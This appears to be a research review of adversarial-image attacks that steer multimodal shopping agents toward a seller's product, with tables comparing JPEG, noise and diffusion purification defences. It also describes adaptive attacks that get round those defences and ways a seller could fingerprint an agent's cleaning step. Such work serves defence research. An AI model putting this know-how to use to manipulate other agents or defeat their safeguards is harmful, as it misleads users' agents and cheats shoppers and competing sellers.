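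Seip and Hein (2026), in *Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration*, built a shop page with five products that all fit the user's request. Without an attack, agents pick any given product about 20% of the time on average, although they favour some products and avoid others. The attack changes one photo by up to 8/255 to draw the model's attention (the internal weights that set how much each part of the input counts) to it. The seller can't control the photo's position or the competing products, so the attack averages over many arrangements. Agents based on four open models chose the altered product 83.7% of the time. The attack had almost no effect on two small commercial models.

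An attack can change a model's answer without changing what the agent does. The agent's software must turn the answer into a command, such as a click on item 21, and item numbers can change when the page reloads. Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution*, therefore counted only the actions the browser carried out. By that measure, earlier visual attacks had average success rates of at most 17.4%, compared with 91.9% for their own attack. Defences adapted to the new attack helped only when they also made the agent much worse at ordinary tasks.

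*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* tests a shopping agent on a single choice of product per page. Each page has a search box naming a product and five cards, each with a photo, a number, a price and a rating. The agent uses Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model that reads pictures and text, and picks the product number that the model scores highest. The attacker alters the photo of one wrong product, which covers about 6% of the page, changing pixel values by up to 64/255, eight times the usual limit. The changes are visible, but two people could identify the products as well as in the original photos.

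Robust accuracy is the share of attacked pages on which the agent still picks the right product. Without a defence, the agent picked the right product on 93.0% of 200 clean pages, but the attack made it pick the altered product on 43 of 60 pages.

### Time and accuracy on full-size pages

A page of 960 × 540 pixels has about 500 times as many pixels as a CIFAR-10 image and eight times as many as the 256 × 256 images that the diffusion model accepts. A purifier can shrink the page to fit, or cut it into overlapping tiles, clean each tile and blend the results. With the overlap used here, a page needs 15 tiles.

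Shrinking the page reduces each product photo from 176 pixels wide to about 47. This lowered clean accuracy by 16.5 points, compared with 3.0 points when the same purifier was applied to tiles. On photographs in which the agent had to read text, the drop from shrinking was 35.7 points.

The experimenters compared these defences:

- DC ("divide and conquer") adds more noise to the parts of the page that most strongly activate the model, and less to the rest. DC-200 removes the noise in 200 steps and DC-4 in four. DC-4+ is DC-4 with more noise on the rest of the page.
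- SSNI estimates a suitable noise level for each tile.
- DiffCAP chooses the noise level with a stopping rule based on image embeddings.
- G@0.2 adds the same amount of noise everywhere and removes it in two steps.
- JPEG-60 compresses the page at quality 60.
- GN-16 adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 16/255 and leaves it there.

JPEG compression works as a defence because it rounds. It describes each block of 8 × 8 pixels as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns, and rounds the strength of each pattern to a multiple of some step Q. If r is the amount that rounding removes from the clean value, an attacker's change d disappears whenever

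|d| < Q/2 − |r|.

With a step of Q = 16, a clean value of 50 rounds to 48, so the difference r is 2 and rounding removes any change smaller than 6. Lower quality settings use larger steps, which remove larger changes but also more of the picture.

The next table gives clean accuracy on 200 pages, with 95% intervals for the loss in accuracy, and purification times on H100 processors. Random purifiers clean several copies of a page and combine the agent's answers for those copies. The last column gives the time per copy multiplied by the number of copies, excluding the agent's reading time.

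| Defence | Clean accuracy | Points lost | Seconds per copy | Copies | Seconds per choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.0% | — | — | — | — |
| JPEG-60 | 90.0% | 3.0 (1.0 to 5.5) | — | — | — |
| GN-16 | 89.6% | 3.4 (0.3 to 6.8) | — | — | — |
| DC-4 | 90.0% | 3.0 (−0.3 to 6.5) | 1.05 | 4 | 4.2 |
| DC-4, shrunken page | 76.5% | 16.5 (11.3 to 22.0) | 0.29 | 4 | 1.2 |
| DC-200 | 90.0% | 3.0 (−0.5 to 6.5) | 45.57 | 4 | 182 |
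| SSNI | 90.5% | 2.5 (0.0 to 5.5) | 12.35 | 10 | 124 |
| DiffCAP | 92.0% | 1.0 (−1.0 to 3.0) | 0.57 | 8 | 4.6 |

The study gives no times for JPEG and noise, but neither uses a neural network, so both should take milliseconds. DC-4 takes about as long for one copy of a whole page as NADD took for one 256 × 256 picture on the same type of processor, because DC-4 uses four steps instead of 29.

Seip and Hein dismissed diffusion purifiers for agents because of "prohibitive latency". Their agents saw four to seven screenshots before choosing a product. Cleaning all of them would take 17 to 29 seconds with DC-4 and 12 to 21 minutes with DC-200. The DC-4 delay might be acceptable for an agent that shops in the background.

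Using fewer copies would save time but reduce accuracy on the text photographs, for which DC-4 took 1.41 seconds per copy. Answers from single copies were 10.8 points less accurate than answers without the defence. A vote over 20 copies, which takes 28 seconds, reduced the loss to 4.0 points.

### Robust accuracy under the two attacks

The table gives robust accuracy with 95% intervals, at a budget of 64/255.

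| Defence | Pages | Non-adaptive attack | Adaptive attack | Interval, non-adaptive | Interval, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG-60 | 60 | 40.0% | 8.3% | 28.3–51.7% | 1.7–16.7% |
| GN-16 | 60 | 39.6% | 12.1% | 28.3–51.3% | 5.0–20.0% |
| DC-4 | 60 | 87.5% | 57.5% | 79.2–94.2% | 45.0–70.0% |
| DC-4+ | 60 | 89.2% | 80.8% | 81.7–95.8% | 70.8–90.0% |
| G@0.2 | 60 | 85.0% | 50.8% | 75.0–93.3% | 38.3–63.3% |
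| SSNI | 20 | 45.0% | 30.0% | 25.0–65.0% | 10.0–50.0% |
| DiffCAP | 20 | 25.0% | 10.0% | 10.0–45.0% | 0.0–25.0% |

With JPEG-60, the agent chose correctly on 24 of 60 pages under the non-adaptive attack and on five under the adaptive one. JPEG-60 also lowered clean accuracy by 3.0 points. GN-16 did about as badly under attack and lowered clean accuracy by 3.4 points. DC-4 lost 30 points under the adaptive attack, but its robust accuracy was still seven times that of JPEG-60. It lowered clean accuracy by the same amount as JPEG-60 and needed about four seconds per choice.

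The non-adaptive test favours the purifiers, because the attacker prepared for the JPEG-60 and added-noise defences but not for diffusion. The attacker used the undefended agent to make eight versions of each photo, and each defence's score is its worst result over them. Because websites process uploaded pictures, the attacker designed three of the versions to survive rescaling, noise, blur and random JPEG compression at qualities 60 to 95. JPEG at quality 10, which is outside that range, scored 68.3% but lowered clean accuracy by 7.5 points.

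JPEG compression can look very effective when the attacker hasn't prepared for it. On the same pages, JPEG and blur kept accuracy at 95.0% to 96.7% under Seip and Hein's attack at 8/255. In Seip and Hein's own tests on a Qwen3-VL agent, JPEG at quality 75 cut the attack's success rate from 93.3% to 21.6%, close to the average for unaltered photos. Including JPEG in the attack raised the rate to 53.3%.

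Adjusting the noise to the page did not measurably improve the more elaborate purifiers. Without its mask, DC-4 scored 3.3 points lower under the non-adaptive attack, with an interval for the drop from −1.7 to 9.2. A fixed noise level with the same clean accuracy as SSNI had 75.0% robust accuracy, compared with SSNI's 56.7% on the same 60 pages. SSNI removes noise in only two steps, so it probably spends most of its 12 seconds per copy estimating a noise level that is too low.

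### Building the adaptive score

For each page and defence, the experimenters computed the adaptive score as follows:

1. Start from the non-adaptive version of the altered photo.
2. Take 60 gradient steps through the whole defence, averaging over two random draws per step if the defence is random. The gradients are exact for the purifiers, and only JPEG needs BPDA.
3. Do this once with free changes to every pixel and once with only broad, low-frequency changes.
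4. Test both results and the non-adaptive photo with fresh random noise, and keep the lowest accuracy of the three.

Testing with fresh noise matters because an attack can overfit to the noise draws it was optimised on, and a real attacker can't choose the draws the agent will use. Rescoring the photos with 32 new draws changed the results for DC-4, DC-4+ and G@0.2 by at most 2.6 points.

This attacker knows the exact page, including the competing products and their positions, which a real seller usually would not. But its search makes only 120 passes through the defence per photo, compared with 4,000 in *ADBM*. If a backward pass takes one to two times as long as a forward pass, and every pass cleans the whole page, 4,000 passes through DC-4 would take 2.3 to 3.5 hours per photo. Testing one photo on each of 60 pages would then take six to nine days on one processor, which is feasible. DC-200,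 which is over 40 times slower, has no adaptive result.

The experimenters continued the attack to 180 steps on 20 pages, which lowered DC-4's accuracy by only 2.5 points, but DC-4 had scored 97.5% on those pages after 60 steps, compared with 57.5% in the main test. If the 20 pages were part of the original 60, DC-4 must have scored 37.5% on the other 40, far too large a difference for a random selection. The paper doesn't explain the higher score. The pages may have been unusually easy, or the check may have used a weaker version of the attack. Either way, the longer attack is poor evidence that 57.5% is close to the lowest accuracy an attacker could cause.

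A second check varied the attack's perturbation limit on ten pages. DC-4 scored 70% at 8/255 and 16/255, 75% at 24/255 and 30% at 128/255. The drop at 128/255 suggests that the attack's gradients work, but with only ten pages, the lack of a decline between 8/255 and 24/255 could be due to either chance or a weak attack.

### What 20 or 60 pages can show

Sixty pages are enough to show that JPEG-60 and GN-16 fail against an attacker who knows about them, and that DC-4 does better under the same kind of attack. DC-4 and G@0.2 are only four pages apart, which is too small a difference to rank DC-4 higher. DC-4+ has a clear lead over DC-4 but loses 5.3 points of clean accuracy, and the paper reports the longer attack only for DC-4 and G@0.2.

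With 20 pages, even large effects are uncertain. SSNI fell from nine correct choices to six, and DiffCAP from five to two. SSNI's interval under the adaptive attack is 10% to 50%, so SSNI could be nearly as good as DC-4 or no better than GN-16.

These bootstrap intervals, computed by repeatedly redrawing pages from the sample, somewhat understate the true uncertainty. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) used simulations to show that bootstrap intervals are too narrow for small samples, and recommended alternatives such as the Wilson interval. For DiffCAP's two pages out of 20, the Wilson interval is 3% to 30%, compared with 0% to 25% from the bootstrap. For JPEG-60's five out of 60, the Wilson interval is 4% to 18%, so the main contrast still holds.

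A test on 273 new pages confirmed the non-adaptive results, with 83.2% for DC-4 and 44.0% for JPEG-60. No such test confirmed the adaptive results, which cover only one model and one page layout.

### How a seller could identify the cleaning step

A seller can run the same shopping agent as its customers on test pages and watch what it does. To check for JPEG-60, for example, the seller could prepare two different photos that become identical after compression. An agent that compresses its input at that quality has to treat them alike. A random purifier might make the agent's choices vary between visits to the same page, although language models can vary for other reasons. Slow purifiers also delay each choice, by about four seconds for DC-4 and two minutes for SSNI.

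Researchers have already extracted similar details from commercial models. *Steal the Patch Size* (Hu, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026) asked models to count the cells in coloured grids. These models cut a picture into square patches, and a model tends to miscount when the cell edges line up with the patch edges, so that each patch contains a single colour. By varying the cell size and adding blank margins, Hu and colleagues worked out the patch size and how the system resizes pictures for several models, including GPT and Claude models. Knowing these details made transfer attacks more effective. The method reveals resizing and padding, so detecting a purifier would need a different test.

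Website owners can also identify visiting agents. *Known By Their Actions* (2026) used actions on the page to identify which of 14 models was controlling a browser, scoring up to 96% on a measure that combines missed and false identifications. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) distinguished seven browsing agents from people and from each other by how they typed, scrolled and moved the mouse. If a product cleans every user's pages the same way, recognising the product is enough to know the defence. A marketplace can add the code needed to record such behaviour, but a seller using the marketplace usually can't.

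Sellers may not need to know the exact cleaning step if they can prepare for several. In a test on text photographs at 8/255, the agent kept 66.9% accuracy with JPEG at quality 20 when the attacker prepared only for qualities from 60 to 95. When the attacker added one altered version made to survive qualities from 10 to 95, accuracy fell to 57.1%, although the attacker still didn't know which quality the agent used.
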